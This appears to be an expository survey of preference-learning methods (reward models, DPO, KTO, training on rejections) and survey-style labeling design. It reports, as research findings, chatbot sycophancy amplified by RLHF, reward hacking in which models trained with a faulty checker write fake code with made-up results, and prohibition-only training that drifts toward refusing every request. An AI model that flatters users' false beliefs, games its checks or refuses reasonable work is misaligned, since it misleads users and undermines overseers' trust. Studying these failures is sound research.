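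In all ten models, most tokens scored low and a few scored far above the rest. The skewness of the scores ranged from 0.07 to 1.76, where 0 is symmetrical. Christian and colleagues also compared the scores with experts' ratings of words from −5 (very negative) to 5 (very positive). In eight of the models, scores rose more steeply with the ratings among positive words than among negative ones.

When the prompt asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. On average the steeper slope also moved to the negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this. The scores for "best" and "worst" were not exact opposites, since many tokens scored low on both prompts and a few noncommittal ones, such as "depends", scored high on both.

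The researchers then compared the models' rankings with those from EloEverything, a website whose visitors had made 1.8 million choices between two items, such as "bike lane" and "sliced bread". On a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation, the models' agreement with people was 0.19 for the 100 items people ranked highest and 0.08 for the 100 they ranked lowest. People ranked the Holocaust last, but most models ranked it substantially higher.

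Christian and colleagues suggest that developers may cause this imbalance by asking labelers which answer is better rather than which is worse. They didn't test the idea, which would require training otherwise identical reward models on answers to each question. One reason to doubt it is that every comparison includes a rejected answer, and the Bradley-Terry loss pushes that answer's score down as strongly as it pushes the chosen answer's score up. The long upper tail could also exist because few tokens are sensible answers to any question. Changing "greatest" to "worst" changes the user's question but not the question labelers were asked, and a reward model should score negative words higher when the user asks about the worst thing.

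A reward model can also inherit biases from the language model it started as. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026), reward models based on Meta's Llama ranked words about achievement and freedom higher than those based on Google's Gemma did, and words about love and friendship lower. On average, five of the ten top-scoring tokens for the Gemma models were about relationships and none were about achievement. For the Llama models, 3.7 were about relationships and 2.3 about achievement. The difference was already in the original language models, and it persisted when the researchers trained new reward models on identical preference data. Anyone testing the effect of question format would therefore have to keep the base model the same.

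### How a small bias grows

Biases that survive fitting can grow during training. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out when this happens for prompts in which the user states a false belief. Let A be 1 if an answer agrees with the user and 0 if it corrects the user, let r be the answer's score, and let η be the strength of optimization, which is 1/β. If training fully achieves its goal, then

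change in the rate of agreement = Cov(A, e^(ηr)) ÷ average of e^(ηr)

where Cov is the covariance, and both it and the average are taken over the starting model's answers. Training makes agreement more common exactly when this covariance is positive, meaning that agreeing answers are overrepresented among the high-scoring ones.

Suppose the starting model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and labelers prefer an agreeing answer to a correction 55% of the time. If all corrections score 0, all agreeing answers score log(55/45), or 0.20. With η at 1, e^(ηr) is 1.22 for agreement and 1 for correction. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × 0.22, or 0.036, and the average is 1.04. Agreement therefore rises by 3.4 points, to 23.4%. Stronger optimization has a much larger effect:

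| η | β | Rate of agreement after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no training) | – | 20% |
| 1 | 1 | 23% |
| 5 | 0.2 | 41% |
| 10 | 0.1 | 65% |
| 20 | 0.05 | 93% |

Training has turned a slight preference among labelers into something the chatbot does almost every time. The source of the five-point tilt doesn't affect the result. If labelers were evenly divided and the wording of the question moved them to 55%, training would amplify that tilt just as much. A starting model that never agreed with false beliefs would be safe in this calculation, because training would have nothing to amplify.

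Real answers vary in quality, which complicates the prediction. Suppose agreeing answers all score 1, while 1% of corrections score 3 and the rest score 0. Weak optimization favors agreement because its average score is higher. Under stronger optimization, with η at 3, the few corrections that score 3 outweigh everything else, and agreement becomes less common.

Counting how often labelers prefer agreement can also mislead. Suppose labelers choose the agreeing answer over the correction 60% of the time in nine out of ten pairings, but only 1% of the time in the tenth. Agreeing answers then win 54% of the time overall. But the average log-odds determine the average score gap, and they are 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60, or about −0.09, so the reward model scores agreement slightly lower on average.

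To measure how often reward models favor agreement, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added a mistaken guess from the user or a challenge to the chatbot's answer. They generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting answers to each prompt and scored them with three public reward models trained on human comparisons. On roughly 30% to 40% of prompts, the agreeing answers scored higher on average. The researchers also used a reward model to pick the best of several answers from a different language model. As the number of candidates grew, agreement became more common on the prompts where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

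On most prompts, the reward models favored correction. The researchers told the language model to support the user in one set of answers and to be accurate in the other, so some of the tilt toward agreement may reflect an encouraging tone rather than agreement itself. They also didn't control for the length of the answers. The three reward models had at most 7 billion parameters, which is small compared with many in commercial use.

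Labelers might favor agreement because it seems kinder, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this bias toward agreement is therefore strongest when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the answers, but they haven't tested this. Users who click thumbs up or down always judge answers to their own prompts, which might have contributed to GPT-4o's sycophancy after OpenAI added those clicks to its reward. Having other people judge the same answers would test the conjecture.

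## How training algorithms weigh endorsements and rejections

A training algorithm could respond unequally to endorsements and rejections even if labelers endorsed and rejected answers in exactly opposite ways. A reward model's loss pushes equally hard on both scores in a pair, but methods that train a language model directly on people's verdicts change the probabilities of answers. Those probabilities must add up to 100% across all possible answers, so whatever one answer loses, others gain.

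### Raising one answer and lowering the other

DPO, which needs no separate reward model, is one of these methods. Feng, Qin and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Analyzing and Understanding the Limitations of DPO*, worked out how strongly its loss acts on each answer. Let x₁ be the chosen answer's probability divided by its probability under the starting model, and x₂ the same ratio for the rejected answer. The loss for one pair is then

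loss = −log [x₁^β / (x₁^β + x₂^β)]

and its slopes with respect to the two ratios are

slope for x₁ = −β × x₂^β / [x₁ × (x₁^β + x₂^β)]

slope for x₂ = β × x₂^β / [x₂ × (x₁^β + x₂^β)]

The size of the first slope divided by the size of the second is x₂/x₁. With plain probabilities, the result is the rejected answer's probability divided by the chosen one's, so the slope is steeper for whichever answer is less likely. At the start of training, x₁ and x₂ are both 1 and the slopes are equal. Once the chosen answer has doubled in probability and the rejected one has fallen to a tenth, the slope for the rejected answer is 20 times as steep. Feng and colleagues conclude that DPO teaches a model to avoid bad answers more readily than to produce good ones.

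Training adjusts the model's parameters, whereas the derivation assumes it can adjust the probabilities directly. A given change in the parameters moves a small probability by only a small amount, which cancels the steeper slope. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) writes the same gradient in terms of log-probabilities, where the pushes on the two answers are equal and opposite. If each log-probability moves by 0.1, a chosen answer at 50% rises to about 55% and a rejected answer at 1% falls to about 0.9%.

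A simpler reason to expect an asymmetry is that a probability can't rise above 100% but can keep halving indefinitely. DPO's loss depends only on the ratio between the chosen and rejected answers' probabilities, so when the chosen answer's probability has little room left to rise, training can still reduce the loss by lowering the rejected answer's.

Yuan (2026), in *The Alignment Tax Is Graded*, measured how much of the gap comes from each side. The experiment trained a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, on 549 pairs of answers about company filings, using a version of DPO with an extra term that keeps the chosen answers likely. Lowering the rejected answers accounted for more than 96% of the growth in the gap. Their probability per token fell by a factor of about a million, while that of the chosen answers hardly changed. (Without the numerical compression that Yuan used in training, the gap was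 less than half as large.)

The model also became 30 percentage points less accurate at sorting queries into five categories, a task the pairs didn't cover, but it remained almost as good at extracting facts from filings. Yuan doesn't attribute this decline to the suppression of rejected answers, because the study had no comparison run without the extra term. The term probably explains why the chosen answers stayed flat, so plain DPO might behave differently.

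### When the preferred answer becomes less likely

Plain DPO often lowers the probability of the chosen answer as well as the rejected one. Suppose the chosen answer falls from 40% to 20% while the rejected answer falls from 20% to 1%. The chosen answer goes from twice as likely as the rejected one to 20 times as likely, so the loss falls. But the combined probability of all other answers, which nobody has judged, rises from 40% to 79%.

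Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024), in *Unintentional Unalignment*, call this likelihood displacement. It is harmless if the probability goes to answers that mean the same thing, such as "yes" instead of "Yes". They trained models to give one-word answers to a single prompt that asked whether the model agreed with a statement. When they trained OLMo-1B to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 85% to as low as 1%, and "Yes" was among the words whose probability rose most.

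Their explanation is geometric. A language model represents each word as a list of numbers, and words with related meanings have similar lists. Training on a pair changes each word's score according to how well its list matches the difference between the pair's lists (chosen minus rejected). In the invented example below, each word has two numbers, one for negation and one for plainness, and "No" minus "Never" is (−0.2, 0.5).

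| Word | Negation | Plainness | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No (chosen) | 1.0 | 0.2 | −0.10 |
| Never (rejected) | 1.2 | −0.3 | −0.39 |
| Yes | −1.0 | 0.2 | +0.30 |

Training makes "No" more likely relative to "Never", as the label specifies. But the two words share most of their negative meaning, which cancels out when one is subtracted from the other. Because "Never" is slightly more negative, the remaining difference pushes the model toward "Yes".

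The same thing happened with whole answers. Razin and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, using pairs of answers the model had written. Its refusal rate on those requests fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and the rate for a smaller model, Gemma-2B-IT, fell from 80.5% to 54.8%. For more than 70% of the prompts, both answers in the pair were refusals, and a reward model had picked the better one. The problem was training on such pairs at all, and more careful judgments of which refusal was better would probably not have helped, since picking at random gave similar results.

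To find the pairs responsible, the researchers devised a score that compares the model's internal representations of the two answers. On UltraFeedback, subsets of pairs with higher scores always produced more displacement, whereas counting how many edits separate the two texts predicted nothing useful. Keeping only the 5% of refusal pairs with the lowest scores prevented the fall in refusals. So did a second remedy, which adds a term rewarding the chosen answer's own probability:

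loss = DPO loss − λ × log(probability of the chosen answer)

where λ sets the strength of the term. Filtering raised the refusal rate more.

Later methods change the algorithm instead. *A Zeroth-Order Paradigm for LLM Preference Alignment* (2026) handles pairs with small margins separately. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) replaces the penalty for drifting from the starting model. Its loss reduced displacement and was competitive with DPO on standard benchmarks. The theory behind it gives a condition that is necessary for avoiding displacement but not known to be sufficient.

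It is unclear how much such changes improve a model overall. *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (2026) compared 20 variants of DPO on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, training each one five times, and none significantly outperformed the original DPO. However, with five runs each and the reported spread of 2.27 points, a variant would have needed a lead of roughly six points to count as significant. The comparison also measured general performance, which can stay the same while refusals disappear.

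### Separate weights for approvals and rejections

DPO needs pairs, but thumbs up and thumbs down come one answer at a time. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, designed a loss for such verdicts. The name stands for Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, after the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. Each answer contributes

loss for an approved answer = λ_D × [1 − σ(β(r − z₀))]

loss for a rejected answer = λ_U × [1 − σ(β(z₀ − r))]

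Here r is the logarithm of the ratio of the answer's probability under the model being trained to its probability under the starting model. The reference point z₀ estimates how far the model has drifted from the starting model on average. If training raised the probability of approved answers through a crude change that affected everything, z₀ would rise too and the loss would not improve. β controls how quickly the loss levels off as r moves away from z₀. The weights λ_D and λ_U set how much each approval (of a "desirable" answer) and each rejection (of an "undesirable" one) counts.

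Because the loss levels off in both directions, KTO learns little from verdicts that the model strongly contradicts. This protects it from mislabeled answers, but it may also ignore correct verdicts that are hard to learn.

These formulas have the same form as the threshold model of yes-or-no verdicts, with z₀ as both the approval and the rejection threshold. KTO therefore assumes complementarity, so it doesn't allow for an answer that is too weak to approve but too good to reject. Adjusting the two weights doesn't separate the thresholds.

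Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend choosing the weights so that

(λ_D × number of approvals) ÷ (λ_U × number of rejections) is between 1 and 1.5

Suppose a developer has 10,000 approvals and 1,000 rejections, and sets λ_D to 1. The rule then puts λ_U between 6.7 and 10. The effect is easiest to see for a group of similar answers that people approve with probability p. Their average loss is

p × λ_D + σ(β(r − z₀)) × [(1 − p) × λ_U − p × λ_D]

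Because z₀ is held fixed at each training step, raising r reduces this loss only if p is greater than a threshold set by the weights, λ_U ÷ (λ_D + λ_U).

| λ_U, with λ_D at 1 | Approvals' share of total weight | Approval rate needed for a push upward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (the default) | 91% | 50% |
| 6.7 | 60% | 87% |
| 10 | 50% | 91% |
| 15 | 40% | 94% |

With the default weights, KTO would promote a kind of answer that only 60% of people approve, although the average approval rate is 91%. With the recommended weights, it would suppress a kind that 85% approve. When λ_U, the weight on rejections, is 10, KTO promotes kinds of answer with above-average approval and suppresses those with below-average approval.

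If the wording of the question, or a habit of clicking mainly when pleased, raises approvals for every answer, grading on a curve raises the pass mark too, which cancels much of the change. It can't correct for a question that changes which answers people like best. It may also push down good answers if nearly all the answers deserve approval.

Ethayarajh and colleagues tested the opposite imbalance. They discarded 90% of the approved examples for Llama-7B, leaving one for every ten rejected ones, and set λ_D to 13.33. KTO still beat DPO. But they had created the approvals and rejections from comparisons by counting every winner as approved and every loser as rejected, which they call a naive assumption. A losing answer may still have been good. *Gradient-Aligned Pair Selection for Personalized Preference Optimization* (2026) found that KTO and three other alternatives to DPO did not consistently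 beat it on two tasks that involved writing Amazon reviews.

### Does loss aversion describe labelers?

KTO borrows from prospect theory, Kahneman and Tversky's account of how people choose between gambles. They found that people are loss-averse, and in 1992 they estimated that a typical person weights losses 2.25 times as heavily as gains. If labelers felt the same way about text, it might make sense to weight a rejection about twice as heavily as an approval.

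KTO weights approvals and rejections equally by default, though, and the recommended range of weights leans toward approvals. In one test with equal numbers of approved and rejected answers, counting rejections double lowered the score on grade-school math problems from 53.5% to 47.0%, and on difficult reasoning tasks from 52.6% to 30.5%. Counting approvals double also lowered the scores, to 43.0% and 45.3%. Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that producing good answers matters more than avoiding bad ones on most benchmarks, but that avoiding bad answers may matter more for tasks such as preventing toxic output.

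None of this measures what labelers feel. A person who bets $100 can lose it, but a labeler who reads a bad answer loses at most some time. KTO also applies its value curve to r, a change in the model's probabilities that labelers never see. The curve's shape does help training, since replacing it with a straight line reduced the reasoning score to 6.1%, but it can stabilize training without describing anyone's psychology. Ethayarajh and colleagues say that a curve based on monetary gambles is "almost certainly different" from how people judge text.

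### Training on rejections alone

If rejections were only the reverse of endorsements, a developer would lose a lot by discarding every endorsement. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (Zhu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) tested the effect of discarding them on two small Qwen models. The models wrote eight solutions to each of 7,500 math problems, and a program checked the final answers. One version learned only from correct solutions, by making them more likely, and another only from incorrect ones, by making them less likely.

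The table shows the percentage of problems that Qwen2.5-Math-7B solved in one try and in at least one of 256 tries, on MATH (a set of competition-style problems) and AIME 2025 (an American competition).

| Trained on | MATH, 1 try | MATH, 256 tries | AIME, 1 try | AIME, 256 tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing further | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 |
| Both, using PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 |
| Correct solutions only | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 |
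| Incorrect solutions only | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 |
| Both, with correct ones at a tenth of the weight | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 |

Training on mistakes alone came within a point of PPO on MATH and kept more variety in the solutions, which helps when a model gets many tries at a problem. The AIME results are less reliable because the competition has only 30 problems, so a gap of 6.6 points is a difference of two problems.

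The method works because lowering the probability of one answer raises the probability of the others, mostly those that were already likely. Suppose the next number in a solution should be 7, and the model gives 50% to 6, 30% to 7, 15% to 2 and 5% to everything else. If training cuts the wrong 6 to 10% and the rest share the gain in proportion, 7 rises to 54% even though no feedback marked it as correct. If 7 had started at 0.1%, it would have reached only 0.18%. Training on rejections therefore relies on the model already giving the right answer a reasonable probability.

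When Zhu and colleagues trained on incorrect solutions alone, performance declined after several hundred steps, but it did not decline when they also included correct solutions at a tenth of the weight. Tang, Zhan and colleagues then repeated the comparison on three models in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025). Training on either kind of solution helped a math-trained Qwen model, and training on both helped it more. Training on only one kind harmed a model distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Qwen3-8B-Base eventually produced garbled text when trained only on incorrect solutions, and guessed answers without working them out when trained only on correct ones. In tests on the math-trained model, weighting correct solutions half as much as incorrect ones worked best.

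Models may also learn more from some mistakes than from others. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier evidence that near misses are more instructive than random errors, and trains a separate model to write wrong solutions with plausible reasoning. In DPO, however, pairs of very similar answers caused the worst displacement.

### Human rejections of harmful answers

Duan, Yi and colleagues (2024), in *Negating Negatives*, used people's verdicts instead of a program's. In safety datasets they found that the preferred answers were often toxic themselves, so they discarded those answers and kept only the rejected ones, for about 14,000 prompts. Simply lowering the probability of rejected answers can ruin a model. Their method, distributional dispreference optimization or D2O, therefore contrasts each rejected answer with the average of K answers that the model writes itself:

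loss = −log σ[β × average of r(own answers) − α × r(rejected answer)]

where r is the same log-ratio as in KTO, and α and β are weights. They set K to 11. Averaging means that one bad answer among the eleven does little harm.

The table gives results for Alpaca-7B, an early chat model. One reward model scored harmfulness (lower is better) and another scored helpfulness (higher is better). GPT-4 judged how often each version beat the original.

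| Version | Harmfulness | Helpfulness | Wins against the original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 1.36 | −11.86 | – |
| Rejected answers only, simply made less likely | 1.21 | −12.01 | 20% |
| DPO on the same prompts | −1.02 | −13.39 | 32% |
| DPO on the full dataset | −3.16 | −13.28 | 40% |
| D2O | −4.27 | −13.17 | 62% |
| D2O without its own answers | −0.91 | −13.49 | 34% |
| D2O without special instructions | 1.09 | −12.45 | 22% |

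Two people who rated answers to 200 prompts without knowing which model wrote them also found D2O the least harmful.

The last two rows matter most for the claim that rejections are enough. The model wrote its own answers under instructions that included moral guidance, and nearly all of the improvement disappeared without those instructions. D2O needs no human endorsements, but it needs examples of acceptable answers, which the model writes by following the developer's instructions.

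### The argument that rejections are more informative

*Via Negativa for AI Alignment* (Cheng, 2026), a position paper without experiments, argues from such results that developers should mainly learn what people reject. Which answer is better depends on who is asking, what they know and what they plan to do, and these factors interact. The right amount of detail, for instance, depends on the reader's expertise. A click on "A is better" reduces all of this to one bit. The clicks may record only a surface feature that usually accompanies quality, such as agreement with the user, and collecting more of them won't recover the rest.

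Many errors don't depend on who is reading. A reader can check whether a citation is fabricated without deciding how friendly the answer should be. Prohibitions also accumulate. Each new one removes some answers and never brings back an answer that an earlier one removed, while two comparisons can contradict each other. Cheng argues that after enough prohibitions, everything that remains is roughly acceptable, because a trained model already writes competently. The philosopher Karl Popper similarly argued that in science, one counterexample refutes a universal claim, but no number of confirmations proves it. A developer using this approach would ask labelers what is wrong with an answer instead of which answer is better.

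When an error is checkable, the verdict doesn't depend much on the labeler's threshold or mood, and a developer learns more from a list of specific faults than from an overall preference. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied which mistakes in feedback are dangerous by training small models on decimal arithmetic with a deliberately faulty checker. When the checker rejected correct answers that used a common formatting mark, the models learned to avoid the mark and reached about the same final accuracy, but later. When it approved any answer containing the word "Certainly", progress stalled early. When it approved any answer containing "python", the models wrote fake code with made-up results, and accuracy fell to nearly zero.

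Mistaken approvals that a model can exploit are thus more harmful than mistaken rejections that it can avoid. This is a reason to check approvals carefully, but not to train on rejections alone, because a person who mistakenly approves a wrong answer has also failed to reject it.

### Where the argument falls short

The mathematics results used verified errors, whereas most feedback on chatbots is disapproval, a difference that Zhu and colleagues stress. When a reward model supplies the scores, training often subtracts the average score of a batch, so an answer that scores 3 counts as bad in a batch that averages 4 and as good in one that averages 2. The rejected answers in D2O had likewise lost comparisons, so they were worse than another answer but not necessarily wrong.

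Human rejections also depend on how the question is worded. In Rugg's poll, more people refused to allow speeches against democracy than would forbid them, so neither answer marks a fixed boundary between right and wrong. Labelers can also miss an error that matches their own beliefs. If they do, asking them "What is wrong?" would still favor answers that agree with them, and training would amplify that bias as it does with comparisons.

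More basically, a model can satisfy any list of prohibitions by refusing every request. "I can't answer that" contains no false statement, malware or private data. As the list grows, the answers it still allows may be mostly refusals, much like the replies of Anthropic's early models trained on harmfulness data. A developer could add "Do not refuse a reasonable request", but deciding which requests are reasonable requires the context that prohibitions were supposed to make unnecessary. Prohibitions can also conflict, for example when a warning about a dangerous person would reveal private information.

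Cheng also cites KTO as a method that succeeds by weighting losses more heavily, but KTO's default weights for approvals and rejections are equal, and its recommended weights favor approvals.

Cheng reserves rejections for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency, and leaves helpfulness, creativity and tone to positive preferences. Duan and colleagues' results fit this division. When they added good answers checked by GPT-4o to D2O's training of another small model, its harmfulness score hardly changed (from −15.13 to −15.35), but its helpfulness score rose from −2.16 to 0.78.

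Whether a rejection is more informative than an endorsement depends largely on which is rarer. Information theory measures a verdict's information, in bits, as

information = −log₂(probability of that verdict)

In Cheng's case, with ten approvals per rejection, an approval carries 0.14 bits of information and a rejection carries 3.46. But if a model is guessing a four-digit code, ruling out one guess carries about 0.0001 bits, while confirming the right one carries 13.3. Rejections therefore suit a capable model that occasionally does something wrong, but if a model hardly ever produces the right answer, someone has to show it one.

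## Designing questions that reduce the asymmetry

Changing the weights on approvals and rejections can't recover information that the labeling question never collected. Survey researchers try to prevent this problem by changing the question, the answer options or the order in which people see them. They have tested most of these changes on opinion surveys and only a few on judgments of AI outputs.

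### Split ballots and balanced wording

A split ballot, which assigns question wordings at random, measures the effect of wording but doesn't remove it. In routine labeling, random assignment also separates that effect from other influences on the labels. For example, if Anthropic had asked for the more harmful answer in randomly chosen conversations, its researchers could have distinguished the effect of that question from the effect of red-teaming.

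The same random assignment can reduce the effect of acquiescence. If half the labelers are asked whether they approve an answer and half whether they reject it, the tendency to say "yes" cancels out when the developer counts a "no" to rejection as acceptance and averages the results. In the threshold model, the average log-odds of acceptance are then r − (t + u)/2, where r is the answer's quality and t and u are the thresholds for approving and rejecting. This average measures quality against the midpoint between the two thresholds, which no labeler used as a standard.

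Suppose 40% of one group approve an answer and 20% of the other reject it. The log-odds of acceptance are −0.41 and 1.39, and their average of 0.49 corresponds to 62% acceptance. That average is the wrong figure both for a developer collecting good examples for a model to imitate, who needs the approval rate, and for one deciding what to block, who needs the rejection rate.

The gap between the two wordings doesn't locate the thresholds either, because acquiescence can hide part of the distance between them.

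Balancing the questions cancels acquiescence only if all labelers share the same slight tendency to agree. Saris, Revilla and colleagues (2010) object in *Comparing Questions with Agree/Disagree Response Options to Questions with Item-Specific Response Options* that balancing puts people who agree with everything near the middle of the scale, where they may not belong. Suppose 70 of every 100 labelers answer consistently and 80% of them like an answer, while the other 30 say yes to anything. Then 86% say yes when asked whether they approve the answer, and 44% say yes when asked whether they reject it. Averaging the 86% with the 56% who didn't reject it gives 71%, which is lower than the 80% approval among consistent labelers.

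Another way to balance a question is to include both sides, as in "Should this answer be approved or rejected?" Labelers then have no statement to agree with, but those who find the answer too weak to approve and too good to reject still have to pick a side. Adding "neither" gives them an accurate option. In the earlier example, where 38% of labelers would approve an answer and 38% would reject it, the other 24% would choose "neither", so one question would be enough to measure both thresholds. This assumes that labelers don't also choose "neither" to avoid thinking.

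Scales for comparing AI answers are often symmetric already. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, for example, offered two strengths of preference for each answer, with "about the same" in the middle. According to Sociometric Research Foundation's *Scales' Symmetry*, the usual argument for symmetry is that a lopsided scale is biased unless its designer knows which way opinion leans. Evidence on whether symmetry improves the data is mixed.

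### Answer options that name the quality

If a labeler disagrees with the statement "This answer has about the right amount of detail," the developer can't tell whether the labeler found too little detail or too much. What survey researchers call an item-specific question avoids this problem by asking how much detail the answer has, with options from "far too little" to "far too much". The labeler also no longer has to translate an opinion about detail into a degree of agreement.

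Saris and colleagues compared the two formats in four experiments within the European Social Survey. All respondents answered three questions on a topic in one format. About an hour of other questions later, randomly chosen groups answered the three again, usually in a different format. From the correlations, the researchers estimated how much of the variation in answers came from people's opinions, from their habits with a format and from random error:

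quality = reliability × validity

Reliability is the share of the variation in answers that isn't random error. Validity is the share of the remainder that reflects people's opinions rather than their habits in using the answer format. For a five-point agree/disagree question about immigrants from poorer countries, reliability was 0.80 and validity was 0.64. Multiplying them gives the question's quality, 0.51, which means that only about half of the variation in answers reflected differences of opinion.

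| Topic | Item-specific quality | Quality with statements to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors' behavior, two questions (14 countries) | 0.74–0.76 | 0.37–0.40 with "usually", 0.18–0.20 with "rarely" |
| Respondents' own jobs (10 countries) | 0.76–0.82 | 0.58–0.64 |
| Admitting immigrants (23 countries) | 0.85–0.89 asked early, 0.76–0.77 asked late | 0.44–0.51 |
| Effects of immigration (23 countries) | 0.76–0.81 | 0.44–0.47 with 5 points, 0.21–0.32 with 11 |

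Statements with "rarely" did worse than statements with "usually", so another drawback of balancing is that the reversed half of the questions may produce poorer data. Adding more points to the agree/disagree scale didn't help either.

The table leaves out the third question about doctors, whether they keep the whole truth from their patients. Its quality was 0.21 in the item-specific format, compared with 0.48 when respondents agreed or disagreed that doctors "usually" do this. Saris and colleagues suspect that respondents didn't know the answer. Labelers who judge answers outside their field may also lack the knowledge they need, and better answer options can't supply it.

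Some of the advantage comes from how the researchers made the comparison. In three of the four experiments, the item-specific questions came first. When the researchers repeated one set of them late in the interview, quality fell by about 0.1 but stayed well above that of the agree/disagree versions. The questions also differed in meaning. In the item-specific version, respondents chose whether the country should allow many, some, a few or no immigrants, while the agree/disagree statement was that it should allow more. Someone happy with a high level of immigration could answer "many" and still disagree with "more".

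Lelkes and Weiss (2015), in *Much ado about acquiescence*, found that item-specific questions were only as reliable and valid as agree/disagree questions, even among the respondents most likely to acquiesce. They used two waves of the 2012 American National Election Study, which asked about political efficacy, the feeling that one can understand and influence politics.

The two results are hard to reconcile. Lelkes and Weiss judged validity by how closely answers correlated with other measures taken at the same time. If quality falls from 0.80 to 0.50, a correlation of 0.40 with another measure should shrink to about 0.32, a drop that should be detectable in a large national survey. Perhaps the benefit depends on the topic. Item-specific options are still the better default for labeling, because they make clear what a negative answer means and require little beyond the time to write them.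 But developers shouldn't count on the large gains that Saris and colleagues found.

Some AI feedback already uses such options. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), an open dataset of human comparisons, defines each point on its scale. Labelers should choose "much better" if one answer is entirely correct and the other contains a major mistake, and "better" if both are correct but one is significantly clearer. Even these definitions overlap, because a two-point difference in helpfulness qualifies as both "better" and "much better".

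Labeling software can also reintroduce a bias toward agreement. To save time, some tools suggest a label and ask whether it is correct. Eckman, Plank and Kreuter (2024), in *Insights from Survey Methodology can Improve Training Data*, warn that labelers may trust such suggestions too much and leave errors in place. Similarly, survey respondents tend to say that an earlier answer still applies when researchers remind them of it. Having labelers give their own verdict before they see the suggestion would avoid this, but would lose much of the time saved.

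### Picking the best and the worst

In best-worst scaling, which Jordan Louviere introduced in 1991, people usually see four items at a time and pick the best and the worst.

In the earlier example about South Africa's president, a labeler ranked four replies in the order C, A, D, B. If the labeler had only picked C as the best and B as the worst, the developer would still know five of the six pairwise preferences:

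- C over A, C over D and C over B, because C is the best
- A over B and D over B, because B is the worst

Only the order of A and D is missing. With n answers, two picks reveal 2n − 3 of the n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so a set of nine would give 15 of 36. Small sets are therefore more efficient. Each answer appears in several sets with different rivals, and the simplest way to score it is

score = (times picked as best − times picked as worst) ÷ times shown

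An answer that is the best in five of eight sets and the worst in one scores 0.5.

Kiritchenko and Mohammad (2017), in *Best-Worst Scaling More Reliable than Rating Scales*, compared the two methods on 3,207 English words and phrases. Twenty workers rated each term from −4 (extremely negative) to 4 (extremely positive). For best-worst scaling, ten workers judged each of 6,414 sets of four terms, picking the most positive and the most negative. Each method used about 64,000 responses.

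The researchers repeatedly split the responses into random halves and compared the rankings from each half. The correlation was 0.98 for best-worst scaling and 0.95 for ratings. The difference was much larger for difficult phrases. For 83 positive phrases with a negation, such as "nothing wrong", the correlation was 0.79 for best-worst scaling and 0.17 for ratings.

Best-worst scaling needed 30% as many responses to match the reliability of the ratings. But each response required reading four terms, so the workers read about 1.2 times as much text. The extra reading hardly matters for single words, but long AI answers take time to read, so best-worst scaling might not save labelers any time.

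Tang, Fabbri and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating Crowdsourcing Protocols for Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Summaries*, tested both methods by having workers judge how faithfully four AI models had summarized 100 articles from each of two news collections, CNN/DailyMail and XSum. For CNN/DailyMail, the correlation between scores from two halves of the workers was 0.88 with best-worst scaling and 0.46 with five-point ratings. For XSum, it was slightly higher with ratings (0.93) than with best-worst scaling (0.90). These correlations are imprecise because they compare the average scores of only four models.

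Tang and colleagues think the difference arose because most CNN/DailyMail summaries were about equally accurate. Raters gave many of them a 4 or a 5, while best-worst scaling made people look for small differences. But *How to Evaluate a Summarizer* (2021) found ranking less reliable than rating when people judged repetition, which most of the summaries avoided completely. This may be because the order of equally good summaries is arbitrary when ties aren't allowed. If both explanations are right, forcing a choice helps when summaries differ slightly but adds noise when they are equally good. A "no clear best" button would let labelers report ties.

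*Alignment Tampering* (2026) had 20 participants pick the best and worst of four chatbot replies to each of 50 prompts, because a full ranking would have been more complicated. The paper didn't compare this format with others, so its survey shows that the format is practical but not that it gives better labels.

### Whether best and worst are opposites

Subtracting an option's worst picks from its best picks assumes that people choose the worst using the same scale in reverse. Hawkins, Marley and colleagues tested this in *The best of times and the worst of times are interchangeable* (2014), using judgments of area and preferences about mobile phones. People picked the best option, the worst or both. Options often picked as the best were seldom picked as the worst, and asking for both didn't change either choice. A single scale could explain all the answers.

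Hawkins and colleagues contrast this with the rather different results for accepting and rejecting options. The results may differ because picking the best or worst of a set requires no threshold.

Other studies found that best and worst choices differ. *Models of Sequential Evaluation in Best-Worst Choice Tasks*, which used a national survey about hair care, concluded that the two choices come from different processes. People tended to pick the worst option first, and they were surer of what they liked least than of what they liked most. Ganzach suggested the reverse, that rejecting is the noisier task, but was discussing choices between two options.

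A model with two settings for certainty shows when such differences matter:

chance of being picked as best is proportional to e^(s × r)

chance of being picked as worst is proportional to e^(−w × r)

Here r is the answer's quality, and s and w are people's certainty when picking the best and worst answers. If s equals w, the choices are exact opposites. If w is larger, worst picks separate the answers more sharply, but the order stays the same and a developer can adjust for the difference. If no single set of values for r fits both kinds of pick, the two questions measure different preferences, and subtracting worst picks from best picks mixes them.

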